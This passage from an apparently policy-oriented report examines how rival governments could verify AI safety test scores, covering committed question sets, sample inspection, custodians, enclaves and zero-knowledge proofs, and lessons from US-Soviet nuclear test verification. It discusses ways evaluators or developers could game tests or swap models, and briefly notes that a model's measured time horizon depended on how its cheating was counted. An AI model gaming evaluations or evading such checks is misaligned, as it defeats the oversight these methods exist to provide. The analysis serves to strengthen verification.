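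The codes stop the evaluator from changing a file after seeing the results, but it might have registered codes for ten versions of the test and revealed only the most convenient one. Numbering the codes and accounting for every number afterwards would prevent that. An evaluator with free access to the model could still try out tests in private before registering anything.

To be able to reveal questions one at a time, the evaluator computes a code for each question, joins the codes in pairs, computes a new code for each pair, and repeats the pairing until one code remains. This takes nine rounds for 500 questions. The evaluator can then prove that a question belonged to the set by showing it with nine of the intermediate codes, which reveal nothing about the other 499 questions.

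After the run, the rival names 50 numbers between 1 and 500, and the evaluator hands over those questions with the model's answers and grades. The evaluator must not know the numbers in advance, or it could take care over those 50 and neglect the rest.

Suppose 25 of the 500 questions are defective, because the answer key is wrong or the task is impossible. The inspection misses every defect only if all 25 are among the 450 questions that stay closed. The chance of that is

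450/500 × 449/499 × … × 426/476 ≈ 0.067,

or about 7%. It falls quickly as the sample grows, but much more slowly if there are fewer defects to find.

| Questions inspected | Chance of missing all 25 defects | Chance of missing all the defects if there are only 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 25 | 27% | 77% |
| 50 | 7% | 59% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 33% |

Inspecting a sample may miss a small number of defects, but a small number has little effect on the score. Five bad questions can move it by at most one percentage point, while 25 can move it by five. Even so, finding no defects in a sample of 50 doesn't show that the test is sound, because by the usual 95% standard it rules out only 28 or more defects. The evaluator also has to replace the questions used in each inspection, because the rival could pass them to its developers.

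Inspection is much worse at finding a slanted choice of topics than a wrong answer key, because a wrong key can be seen in a single question while a slant exists only in the set as a whole. An institute that wants its country's model to look harmless, and knows that the model is poor at attacking websites, could write 300 sound questions about websites in a set of 500 hacking questions. A sample of 50 would contain about 30 website questions, but a set split evenly between websites and other targets could also produce that many by chance.

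The evaluator can make a slant in the questions easier to find by publishing, before the run, a list of topics and the number of questions on each. The sample then gives a rough check that the evaluator kept to the list. Whether the list is fair remains a matter of judgement, as was CAISI's decision to give abstract puzzles as much weight as mathematics.

### Old questions, shared questions and custodians

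An evaluator can retire a whole set of questions after a year or two and publish it. The rival can then check the questions for bias as well as defects, and rerun the test on any open-weight model. These checks come too late for the decision the score informed, but they add to the institute's track record. Staff also have a reason to write questions carefully if they know critics will read every one. However, questions about weapons may never be safe to publish, and the rival can't rerun the test on closed models that the developer has since withdrawn.

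The evaluator also needs new questions to replace the old ones. MLCommons, which produces the AILuminate safety benchmark, keeps a reserve of prompts that no model has processed. If the new questions are harder, a falling score is weak evidence that the model has become worse, so the old and new sets must share some hidden questions to make their scores comparable.

Two governments could instead each write half the questions and publish separate scores for each half. Suppose an American model leads a Chinese one by 12 points on the American half and trails it by 6 on the Chinese half. With 250 questions in each half, a swing of 18 points is unlikely to be luck. Either the writers favoured their own side's models or a developer had seen its own government's questions. Readers couldn't tell which from the scores, but they could see that the ranking depends on who wrote the test. If the American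 model led by similar margins on both halves, Beijing could hardly blame the questions. Both governments might still avoid subjects that neither wants to discuss, such as abilities their own armed forces hope to use.

If a custodian held the questions for both sides and released only scores, neither government would have to show the other its questions. Trask and colleagues describe a commercial example. Suppliers wrote MLCommons' prompts under strict confidentiality agreements, and MLCommons didn't share them widely even within its own working groups. A non-profit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), then encrypted the prompts for the test, decrypted the model's answers and graded them. Google, which owned the model, was not supposed to see any of it.

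A reader who trusts the custodian can trust that neither side secretly changed the score. But the custodian can leak the questions, make mistakes or give in to pressure, and two rival governments have to agree on who it should be. Technical methods can reduce how much anyone has to trust the custodian.

### Running the test inside a sealed processor

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, encrypts everything it holds in memory so that the machine's owner can't read it. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and publishes a certificate for it. As the enclave starts, the chip computes a code for each layer of software it loads and signs the list of codes. If the software is public, outsiders can build their own copy, compute its codes and check them against the signed list before sending in anything secret.

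Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to use enclaves for safety tests in three steps:

1. The developer may first load the full model into an enclave, which makes a compressed copy and signs a statement that the copy came from that model. This allows a test on hardware too small for the original.
2. The developer and the evaluator each send encrypted files to a fresh enclave, one sending the model and the other the test. The enclave runs the test and releases a single total. It signs a statement tying that total to the codes of the model and the test, and publishes the statement in a public log.
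3. Customers then use the model inside another enclave, which compares the model's code with the log and shuts down if they differ. Each answer comes with a signed statement that the tested model produced it.

The last step would give the ministry in the opening case evidence that the company released the model the institute tested, which no inspection of the questions can provide. But the company would have to serve its customers from enclaves, a much larger commitment than running one test in them.

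The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's enclaves with a small open-weight model, Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to 4 bits per parameter. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering exam questions, summaries and toxic requests. The compressed model answered 51.4% of the exam questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor. So a signed statement that one model is a compressed copy of another doesn't mean the two perform equally well.

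The prototype was also slow and expensive. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on the graphics processor, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares an ordinary processor with a graphics processor and leaves out the enclave. The enclave roughly doubled the cost, and the rest of the increase came from using an ordinary processor, which runs language models slowly. At the prototype's speed, one machine would need about 15 years to produce the 875 million tokens that the British institute's 70-task hacking test allows.

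Graphics processors with built-in enclaves have since removed much of that problem. Trask and colleagues used one, Nvidia's H100, to test Google's closed model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on MLCommons' reserve prompts. They and Singapore's AI safety institute also tested the model on private prompts about harmful content in Singapore. They put the computing overhead below 5%, a figure that comes from Nvidia. In an earlier trial in 2024, the British institute and Anthropic tested only GPT-2, by then an obsolete model, on five questions.

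The enclave runs nothing until both sides have approved it, but each side may have secret code as well as secret data. The evaluator can't safely approve code it hasn't read, because the code might copy the questions out of the enclave. The proposed solution lets each side hide parts of its code while software confirms that the hidden parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data outside.

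The pilot didn't fully meet this standard. Gemini depended on Google's own software, which would have taken too much work to rewrite, so AVERI accepted code that it could not completely inspect. Google owned the model and the cloud, and it also signed and verified the chip's statement. Most of the paper's authors work for Google or for OpenMined, which wrote the enclave software. The paper doesn't report the model's score. The pilot is good evidence that the arrangement can work between organisations that already cooperate, though even for them, legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing.

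### Proving a score with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a reader that a statement is true without revealing why it is true. South and colleagues gave the first general demonstration of such proofs for test scores. Their proofs show that the model identified by a particular code produced specific answers to specific questions, while the developer keeps the model itself secret.

They translated the model into a long list of arithmetic steps and derived two keys from it, one for making proofs and one for checking them. They then ran the model on the test as usual and made a proof for each answer. They either bundled the proofs or combined them into a single proof of the total score that kept the answers private. A customer who later doubted that the company was still using the same model could demand a proof for any answer.

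However, their largest language model had only 250,000 parameters, and each token it wrote needed a separate proof that took 46 minutes. Kimi K3 has about 11 million times as many parameters.

Later systems handle far larger models. *DiFR* (2025) reports that zkLLM, from 2024, needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, after 986 seconds of preparation. On that basis, it cites an estimate of about 41 days for a 2,000-token answer. The estimate assumes a separate proof for every token, but newer systems prove a finished text all at once. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (April 2026), Bicakci still considered proofs impractical for models with tens of billions of parameters.

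That was out of date by November. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. He also describes a competing system, Anthropic's FlashProve, that handles Llama 4 Maverick, a model with about 400 billion parameters that uses about 16 billion for each token.

| System | Largest model | Reported speed | Hides the weights |
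|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | 250,000 parameters | 46 minutes per token | Yes |
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 13 minutes per pass, after preparation | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion | About 111 tokens a second, in batches | Yes |

The speeds in the last two rows measure different things. Sable proves every token of an answer, including where the answer stopped. By default, FlashProve reads a 1,024-token passage and proves only the next token. It can check every token of a stored answer, but against a looser standard.

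At Solberg's prices, proving a test of 500 questions with 4,096 tokens each would cost about $32 and take 13 hours. But each Sable proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, or 40 such tests. Sable therefore suits open-weight models, but a rival with enough computers could rerun those itself. Sable could still help a small country that can't run a large model, because checking a proof takes 19 seconds on one processor core and doesn't require the weights.

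Sable's proof also applies to a slightly different model from the one people normally use. Computers usually run language models with rounded decimals, and the last digits can vary between machines. Solberg replaced these with whole-number arithmetic, which gives the same result on every machine. The converted model chose a different next token from the original in 13.7% of positions and scored 81.8% instead of 83.2% on a standard exam. If the company released the original, the proof would be only approximate evidence of its safety.

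These proofs are not yet feasible for tests of agents. Sable's longest measured text has 16,384 tokens, while the British institute allows 2.5 million for a single attempt at a hacking task. The proofs also cover only the model's calculations, so they don't show that the practice network worked properly or that a break-in succeeded.

Random checks are a compromise that takes less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the model's owner commits to the intermediate values of a run and then opens a random part of them. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove a run of a 7-billion-parameter model. But every check reveals some of the weights, and a random check can miss a small change.

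*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to keep the weights hidden by running the random checks inside an enclave. The developer runs the model at close to normal speed and records codes at intervals. The customer later picks a section, and the enclave recomputes only that part, so it never has to hold the whole model. The customer's choice stays hidden until the check so the developer can't prepare for it.

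Proofs and enclaves protect different secrets. Whoever makes a proof has to run the model on the questions, so they see the questions. A proof works well when a state institute already holds both its country's model and its own questions and wants to convince a foreign reader. A proof doesn't help CAISI hide its questions from a Chinese developer that keeps its model closed, because the developer would have to make the proof.

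| Arrangement | Developer sees the questions | Evaluator sees the weights | What the parties have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's online service | Yes | No | The developer's promise not to keep the questions or switch models |
| Evaluator downloads the model | No | Yes | The evaluator's account of the test |
| Enclave | No | No | The chipmaker, the host and the approved code |
| Zero-knowledge proof by the developer | Yes | No | The mathematics and the checking software |

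### When the chipmaker answers to a rival

The guarantee in *Double Blind Evals* fails if the chipmaker and the cloud provider work together against the user. Trask and colleagues consider the guarantee strong when users think such collusion is unlikely, a reasonable assumption for most commercial customers. But the pilot used Intel and Nvidia chips in Google's cloud, and an official in Beijing would see three American companies subject to the same government.

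The chipmaker's certificates are the weakest point. If a chipmaker certified a false key, under orders or after a theft, an ordinary computer could pass for an enclave and sign any score. Users also can't rebuild the lowest layers of the chip's software, because the manufacturer keeps the source code secret. There is no evidence that an American chipmaker has faked a certificate for an AI test, but Beijing couldn't rule it out, and Washington would have the same doubt about an enclave certified by a Chinese manufacturer.

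Security also depends on who has the machine. Researchers have already broken several kinds of enclave, and noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Nvidia doesn't claim the H100's protection withstands sophisticated physical attacks. A state that hosts the test in its own building has the time and laboratories to attempt such an attack.

The developer's country has the stronger case for hosting a test of a closed model, because an evaluator can replace leaked questions but a developer can't recall leaked weights. The visiting evaluator should then bring only questions whose exposure it could accept. That rules out most classified questions about weapons, which may be the ones it most wants to ask.

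Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the same test on several kinds of enclave, so that each reader can rely on the one they trust. Two rivals could use one American and one Chinese chip. If both produced the same score, neither government could easily have invented it alone. This weakens secrecy, because breaking either enclave would expose the model and the questions. The method is therefore best suited to testing open-weight models, whose weights are already public, with questions that the evaluator is about to retire.

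Zero-knowledge proofs avoid most of this, since readers can check them on their own computers with their own software. But some proof systems, including the one South and colleagues used, depend on public numbers that someone generated from a secret. Anyone who kept that secret could forge proofs. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025), from Zhejiang University, describes a system that needs no such secret, so a method acceptable to both governments wouldn't have to come from an American company. Software errors are a separate risk. According to Solberg, Anthropic had a computer verify the mathematics behind FlashProve but only tested the programs that carry it out. Each government would be wise to write its own checking program.

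### A correct record of a weak test

Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs can certify a score, but not that the testers did enough to elicit the model's capabilities. If the institute in the opening case gave its country's model only one short attempt at the practice network, either method could correctly certify a score of zero.

Bicakci proposes a method for public agencies that use AI to help judge grant applications. The agency wants to hide its marking guide so that applicants can't tailor their applications to it, while auditors want to know that it used the same guide for everyone. An enclave can sign a record that links the application, the model, the guide and the resulting score. State evaluators who use an AI model to grade their tests could use such records to prove that they marked American and Chinese models by the same hidden standard. But as Bicakci makes clear, the record can't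 show that the standard was sensible or the judgement good.

An evaluator can disclose its elicitation methods, such as prompts and tools, while keeping the tasks secret. It could also let the rival submit its own prompts and tools to run on the same hidden questions in the same enclave. If the test measures a dangerous ability, the higher of the two scores is the better estimate. Both sides would have to inspect the rival's code, since its tools might leak the questions.

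A sealed test also has to follow a fixed plan, whereas good testers change their approach after reading the model's answers. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argue that outside evaluators also need to examine a model's internal workings, because questions and answers alone can miss hidden weaknesses. They list theft by nation-states among the risks of doing this remotely, and recommend combining enclaves with contracts and physical security. They would prefer evaluations at the developer's premises, where observers could also see how much effort the testers made, but considered them unfeasible at the time.

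## What did arms control teach about trusting a rival's measurements?

In 1988, near the end of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's teams measure nuclear explosions at their secret test sites. For the previous fourteen years, the two governments had relied on readings taken from far away and disagreed about what those readings meant.

In March 1960 Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of chemical explosive underground in Kyrgyzstan. Soviet negotiators reported that it had shaken the ground as much as a 5-kiloton nuclear test in Nevada would have (a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT). The American physicist Albert Latter did not accept this, because the Soviets had given no "confirmatory details". Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998) explain in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions* that the Soviet statement makes sense now that seismologists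 know how much the rock differs between the two countries' test sites. The statement was probably about right, though Latter had good reason to doubt it without supporting evidence.

### One signal, two yields

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. From 1976 it limited underground nuclear tests to a yield, or released energy, of 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The limit had little to do with what instruments could measure. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) recounts that Nixon had proposed 100 kilotons in Moscow before his defence secretary insisted on at least 150, which would hardly constrain American weapons designers.

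Neither side had inspectors at the other's test site, so each estimated the yields of the other's tests from seismic waves. Seismologists measured the waves at many distant stations and averaged the measurements into a magnitude, m. They converted the magnitude into a yield, Y, with a formula of the form m = a + b log Y. The constants a and b must come from explosions of known yield, and the Americans used their own tests in Nevada and French ones in the Sahara.

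The rock deep under Nevada is hot and absorbs much of an explosion's energy. The rock under Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, is cold and solid and transmits the waves strongly. The same bomb therefore produces a larger signal in Kazakhstan. Khalturin and colleagues give a formula for each site, with Y in kilotons and logarithms to base 10:

Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

Semipalatinsk: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

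Suppose a Soviet test registers magnitude 6.1. The Nevada formula gives log Y = (6.1 − 3.92)/0.81 ≈ 2.69, or about 490 kilotons, more than three times the limit. The Semipalatinsk formula gives log Y = (6.1 − 4.45)/0.75 = 2.2, or about 160 kilotons, an excess too small to distinguish from measurement error.

The same formulas show how Soviet tests that complied with the treaty could have looked like violations. A Soviet test of 150 kilotons would register a magnitude of about 6.08, which the Nevada formula converts to roughly 470 kilotons. Without a correction, any Soviet test above about 44 kilotons would appear to break the treaty. These figures are illustrative because the constants the US government used were classified.

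Published formulas for the same site also differ. The National Academies' *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) cites another for Nevada. In *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* (1991), the seismologist Lynn Sykes derived one for the south-western part of Shagan River, the area where the Soviets held their largest tests at Semipalatinsk.

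| Formula for m | Site | Yield at magnitude 6.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.92 + 0.81 log Y | Nevada | 490 kilotons |
| 3.87 + 0.86 log Y | Nevada | 390 kilotons |
| 4.45 + 0.75 log Y | Semipalatinsk | 160 kilotons |
| 4.48 + 0.79 log Y | South-western Shagan River | 110 kilotons |

Sykes recalculated the magnitudes by his own method, which may explain part of the difference between the last two rows. Both Kazakhstan formulas give less than half the yield of either Nevada formula.

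American officials had evidence of the problem long before the treaty. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device on an Alaskan island, where the rock transmits seismic waves well. The Nevada formula gave its yield as 300 kilotons.

### From a cautious estimate to an accusation

When the limit took effect in 1976, the Air Force centre that monitored foreign tests began reporting Soviet yields well above it. The Carter administration complained privately, and Moscow rejected the complaint. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the centre's estimates needed a correction for the rock. According to van der Vink and Paine, the panel then recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested, to be sure it did not underestimate Soviet tests.

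The two formulas above give a full correction of about 0.4 magnitude units near the 150-kiloton limit. If an analyst subtracts only 0.2, a Soviet test exactly at the limit comes out at about 265 kilotons. An officer preparing for the worst might reasonably want an estimate that errs high, but the same estimate is poor evidence of a treaty violation. From 1981 to 1990, American administrations repeatedly accused Moscow of "likely" violations.

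The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank critical of the treaty, argued in *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* that the Carter administration had introduced the correction to avoid confronting the Soviet Union, lowering estimates that had been around 300 kilotons. But the Alaskan explosion, an American test of known yield, had shown the need for a correction twelve years earlier, even if the timing of the administration's change does look convenient.

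Officials also misused the margin of error. In the 1970s seismologists thought their estimates were accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of readings of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might have been as large as 300. That was possible but very unlikely, because a 300-kiloton test would register 150 or less only about one time in 40.

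A government also couldn't plan to cheat within the margin of error, because it couldn't know which way the error would fall. If the errors are random and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a 200-kiloton test has about a one-in-five chance of registering as 150 kilotons or less. The chance that five such tests would all escape notice is less than one in 2,000.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, applied the same methods to Soviet and American tests. Depending on the method, about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests had estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, as did about the same number of American tests. Washington had accused only the Soviet Union of likely violations, but the office considered both sets of results consistent with compliance. Because the estimates are imprecise, some will come out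 above the limit when a country tests close to it.

Van der Vink and Paine blame a conflict of interest, since the institutions that judged whether the treaty was verifiable also opposed further limits on testing. They quote a former Pentagon official who wrote that some colleagues valued long arguments about verification because these delayed a complete ban. Their own position needs the same scrutiny, since Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group that wanted a ban. Van der Vink had also directed the study for Congress, so their account and that study are not independent.

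The treaty required each side, after ratification, to give the other the yields of two tests from every geologically distinct testing area, so that both could calibrate their formulas. The Senate held back from ratifying partly because senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately. Without ratification, the United States did not get the data that would have improved its measurements.

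### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

Scientists outside government made the first breakthrough. In May 1986 the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to install three temporary seismic stations around the test site in Kazakhstan. The Soviet Union had suspended its nuclear tests the previous August and didn't resume them until February 1987, so at first the stations had no Soviet nuclear explosions to record. They could still measure background noise and how well seismic waves travelled through the local rock.

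The agreement also provided for chemical explosions of known size. One station clearly recorded a 10-ton explosion from 255 kilometres away, even though waves from a large earthquake near New Zealand were arriving at the same time.

Explosions of known size can mislead too. In joint American-Soviet experiments in September 1987, two 9-ton charges produced magnitudes of 3.05 and 3.1, according to Khalturin and colleagues' list. A 20-ton charge at the Semipalatinsk site produced only 2.7. Khalturin and colleagues list that explosion as having blown out, or broken through to the surface, which probably wasted much of its energy. A seismologist who knew the charge's size but not about the blowout would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the rock.

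In July 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install 12 seismic stations in the Soviet Union. The White House rejected the idea, and a Pentagon witness complained that seismologists had "no hard data" for estimating the yields of Soviet nuclear tests. The following April a consortium of American universities, the Geological Survey and the Soviet Academy set up a joint programme. It came to include a similar number of stations in the United States that sent their data to Moscow.

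### Each side measures the other's test

The Reagan administration preferred a method called CORRTEX, which requires visitors at the test site. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments on the surface record how quickly it shortens. Engineers then calculate the yield from the speed of the shock wave and the properties of the rock.

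Officials said CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3 at Soviet sites, compared with a factor of two for seismology. The comparison was unfair because CORRTEX needed detailed knowledge of the rock, which would also have improved the seismic estimates. According to van der Vink and Paine, a one-metre error in the distance to the bomb changes CORRTEX's yield estimate for a 150-kiloton test by about 50 kilotons.

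The two governments decided to try the methods side by side. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats, and the foreign ministers signed the agreement in May 1988. Each country would explode one device of 100 to 150 kilotons while the other's team measured it on site. The Nevada test took place on 17 August and the Semipalatinsk test on 14 September.

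For the Soviet test, The New York Times reported an American on-site measurement of 115 kilotons and a Soviet one of 122, a difference of about 6%. For the American test in Nevada, The Washington Post reported CORRTEX readings of 155 to 163 kilotons, which would have put the test over the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismometers, the kind of instrument Washington had dismissed as unreliable, measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield.

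The American negotiator, Paul Robinson, said the yield was clearly below the limit and that neither side had a problem with it. He was probably right, since both readings were well within CORRTEX's stated margin of error. But readings slightly above 150 kilotons had helped put Soviet tests on Washington's list of likely violations.

The leader of the Soviet technical team in Nevada, Viktor Mikhailov, thought the main result was the chance to talk to American nuclear physicists, and other participants remembered trust growing. But they were looking back fondly on a success, and relations were improving anyway. The clearest sign of progress was the US government's compliance report of February 1990, which no longer accused Moscow of likely violations and said only that "past evidence suggested" some. In September the Senate approved the treaty, with new rules for verification.

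### What they exchanged and what they still disputed

In June 1988, before the joint tests, the two governments finally exchanged technical data, including the yields of five past tests at each site. The treaty gave neither side a way to check the other's figures, and the Office of Technology Assessment reported that many experts questioned the usefulness of the data for that reason.

Outside scientists couldn't check the figures either, because they stayed secret. An NRDC scientist testified under oath that a Soviet deputy foreign minister had said his side suggested publishing data from the joint experiment and the Americans refused. The former American ambassador to the talks declared that the two sides had never agreed on publication. A lawsuit to obtain the data ended without a release after the Soviet Union dissolved.

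In 1989, Soviet scientists published the yields of many older explosions. Sykes checked these figures before using them. He fitted a formula for estimating yield to explosions elsewhere in the world, leaving out the newly published yields, and corrected for the rock at Shagan River. His estimates agreed closely with the Soviet figures. After adding the Soviet data, he calculated 154 kilotons for a test the Soviets had put at 165, and 138 for one they had put at 140. Ringdal and Marshall (1989) analysed 96 explosions at the same site, using data from Norwegian and other stations. Their yields agreed with Sykes's to within about 15%, although they had calibrated their formula on a different explosion.

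Sykes concluded that all the Shagan River tests from 1976 to mid-1988 were consistent with the limit. But five had estimates between 157 and 170 kilotons, and he could not rule out violations of 10% or less. He could have caught a large violation, since a 1973 test, from before the limit applied, stood out clearly at 193 kilotons.

The National Academies reported that by 1997 American and Russian seismologists had worked together closely enough that the yields at the major test sites were known. Scientists still use the declared yields. In *Magnitude-yield relation for Soviet Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*, Peacock (2026) fitted a new formula to the yields that the Soviets had announced for explosions for civilian purposes, excluding those in cavities or near the surface.

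Suspicion remains about nuclear tests too small to measure well. The Office of Technology Assessment thought seismologists could monitor explosions above 10 kilotons with high confidence but could not reliably identify hidden ones below 1 or 2 kilotons. Setting off a bomb in a large cavity can make its low-frequency signal 70 times weaker. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), an American think tank, quotes an official assessment that the United States does not know how many nuclear experiments with a self-sustaining chain reaction, "if any", Russia conducted in 2019. The State Department's 2022 report also accused Russia of breaking its promise not to test, but it put additional details in a classified annex, where Russia and others without clearance could not check them.

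### Declarations with inspectors, and without

In the nuclear treaties that followed, inspectors checked each side's declarations. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, each side declared how many banned missiles it had and where they were. Inspectors checked the counts, watched the destruction of nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991, and permanently monitored one missile plant in each country from outside.

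The right to inspect under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended in 2001, so when the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, neither country could send inspectors to check. Russia denied the charge and accused the United States of placing forbidden launchers in Europe. In January 2019 Russian officers displayed the missile to foreign attachés and reporters, but American officials stayed away, arguing that they could not determine its range from a static display. The United States left the treaty that August.

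The START treaty of 1991 went further by requiring raw data from missile flight tests. With narrow exceptions, each side had to transmit its measurements without encryption and then hand over recordings and the information needed to interpret them, so that its rival could work out the missile's performance for itself.

New START, in force from 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors chose a missile at short notice and counted the warheads on it. Since the host didn't know which missile they would choose, it had to keep the whole declaration accurate.

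Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in 2022, then suspended its participation and stopped sharing data in 2023. The United States could still count silos and submarines by satellite, but not the warheads on each missile, and American officials said they could no longer confirm that Russia was keeping to the warhead limit. The treaty expired in February 2026.

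The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has never had inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then built a huge secret weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1986 the members agreed to confidence-building measures, which were yearly reports on their laboratories and on unusual outbreaks of disease. The Soviet Union sent reports that left out the weapons programme, and no one had the authority to check them.

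Foreign governments learned most of what they knew about the programme from defectors, beginning with the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989. In January 1991 American and British experts visited four of its institutes. Their hosts obstructed them, but the visitors still saw equipment that made little sense for defensive research. The following year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the anthrax outbreak.

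| Agreement | What each side declared | What the rival could check | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold Test Ban | Yields of selected tests, from 1988 | Seismic signals from abroad, and on-site measurements from 1988 | A wrong correction produced false alarms |
| INF | Numbers and locations of missiles | Counts, destruction and one plant in each country, until 2001 | A dispute arose after inspections had ended |
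| START | Missile numbers and flight-test recordings | Both, through inspections and its own receivers | Expired in 2009 |
| New START | Missile and warhead numbers | Warheads on missiles that inspectors chose | Russia ended inspections, then stopped sharing data |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Laboratories and outbreaks | Nothing, without the host's consent | The Soviet Union concealed a weapons programme |

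The inspected treaties also succeeded because they covered large objects that are hard to hide. Inspectors under a biological weapons convention might still have missed some laboratories. But the Soviet reports show that a declaration is worth little when the state making it expects no one to check it.

### What carries over to AI

China took no part in the American-Soviet nuclear treaties, so Washington and Beijing have no similar record of inspecting each other's weapons, although China accepts international inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Some researchers still see the nuclear tests of 1988 as a useful precedent. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) cite those tests in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* and conclude that verification methods and shared protocols may be particularly suitable for joint research. They warn that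 testing AI systems for dangerous biological or nuclear knowledge could expose national secrets.

The yield dispute suggests that two evaluators should calibrate their tests on a shared case before arguing about a disputed one. CAISI and a Chinese institute could each test the same downloadable models, ideally one American and one Chinese, using harmless tasks. If the Chinese institute's scores were consistently six points lower, readers could allow for that in its other results. Neither institute would need to share secrets or access a closed model.

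However, a correction for AI tests would probably be less stable than one for rock. CAISI's set-up lowered DeepSeek V4 Pro's software score more than Opus 4.6's, so no single correction would have fitted both. Seismologists had a milder version of this problem: Sykes had to divide Shagan River into three areas, because without a correction his estimates for tests in the north-east would have been about a third too low. But the rock stayed the same throughout the dispute, while developers release new models every few months. The joint nuclear experiment took nine months from the first announcement to the second explosion, about as long as OpenAI took to get from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. An AI calibration would have to take weeks, and the institutes would have to repeat it whenever they changed their tools or a new kind of model appeared.

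AI evaluators also have no equivalent of the kiloton. American and Soviet physicists agreed on what a kiloton was, even when they disagreed about how many a test had released. METR's time horizon resembles a unit, but its value for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. Two governments could still agree on something narrower, such as the number of steps a model completes in a particular simulated attack. The Americans and Soviets could measure tests against the 150-kiloton limit even though it did not mark the point at which bombs became dangerous. But a model, unlike a bomb, can be trained to do well or badly on a known set of tasks.

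Raw data is more useful than a rival's conclusions because the recipient can analyse it in other ways. For AI tests, the raw data includes transcripts, which a rival's developers could also use as training material. The flight recordings exchanged under START were sensitive too, but both governments shared them because each received the same in return. AI institutes could begin with transcripts from open-weight models on tasks they were about to retire. They could also follow Sykes's method and use their own data to estimate a rival's published scores before looking at those scores. If the estimates closely matched the scores they could check, the rival's other scores would be more believable.

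The hardest part of arms control to reproduce for AI is the independent check. The Norwegian seismic array recorded a Soviet explosion of a quarter of a kiloton from 3,800 kilometres away, and Moscow could not prevent the recording. A closed model that a company tests in its own data centre produces no comparable signal. Outsiders can verify almost nothing about an unreleased model without the developer's help, so the principle of "trust, but verify" that Dong Ting invokes requires more of AI companies than it did of missile forces. Open-weight models come closest to nuclear tests because outsiders can check them independently.

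*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists confirming that the right model is being tested among the main difficulties of testing a rival's AI. Arms inspectors could identify a missile by its serial number. A hash, which is a code computed from a model's file, identifies that file just as exactly, but a small amount of retraining changes the hash and may leave the model's abilities almost untouched. Inspectors could also watch a missile being cut up, whereas no one can prove that a company has deleted its last copy of a model. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to help, and the cases of defectors from the Soviet weapons programme support this. But Pasechnik defected about fifteen years after that programme began, and a similar delay would be far too long for a ministry that must decide about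 a model's release next week.

One advantage of copying an AI model is that two institutes with the same model file can rerun a disputed test the next day, whereas nobody could repeat a nuclear test to find out whether an odd reading was an accident.

The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty came with an understanding that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, and later treaties set up commissions to discuss complaints in private. AI evaluators would also face false alarms. Suppose two honest institutes run the same model on 20 benchmarks and flag any gap in scores that would occur by chance only 5% of the time. If the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that they will flag at least one benchmark. The institutes should therefore agree in advance how large a gap triggers a rerun, who carries it out, and what each government may say in public until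 it is finished. New START's commission was due to meet twice a year, which might be too slow for AI because a disputed model could have a successor before the next meeting.

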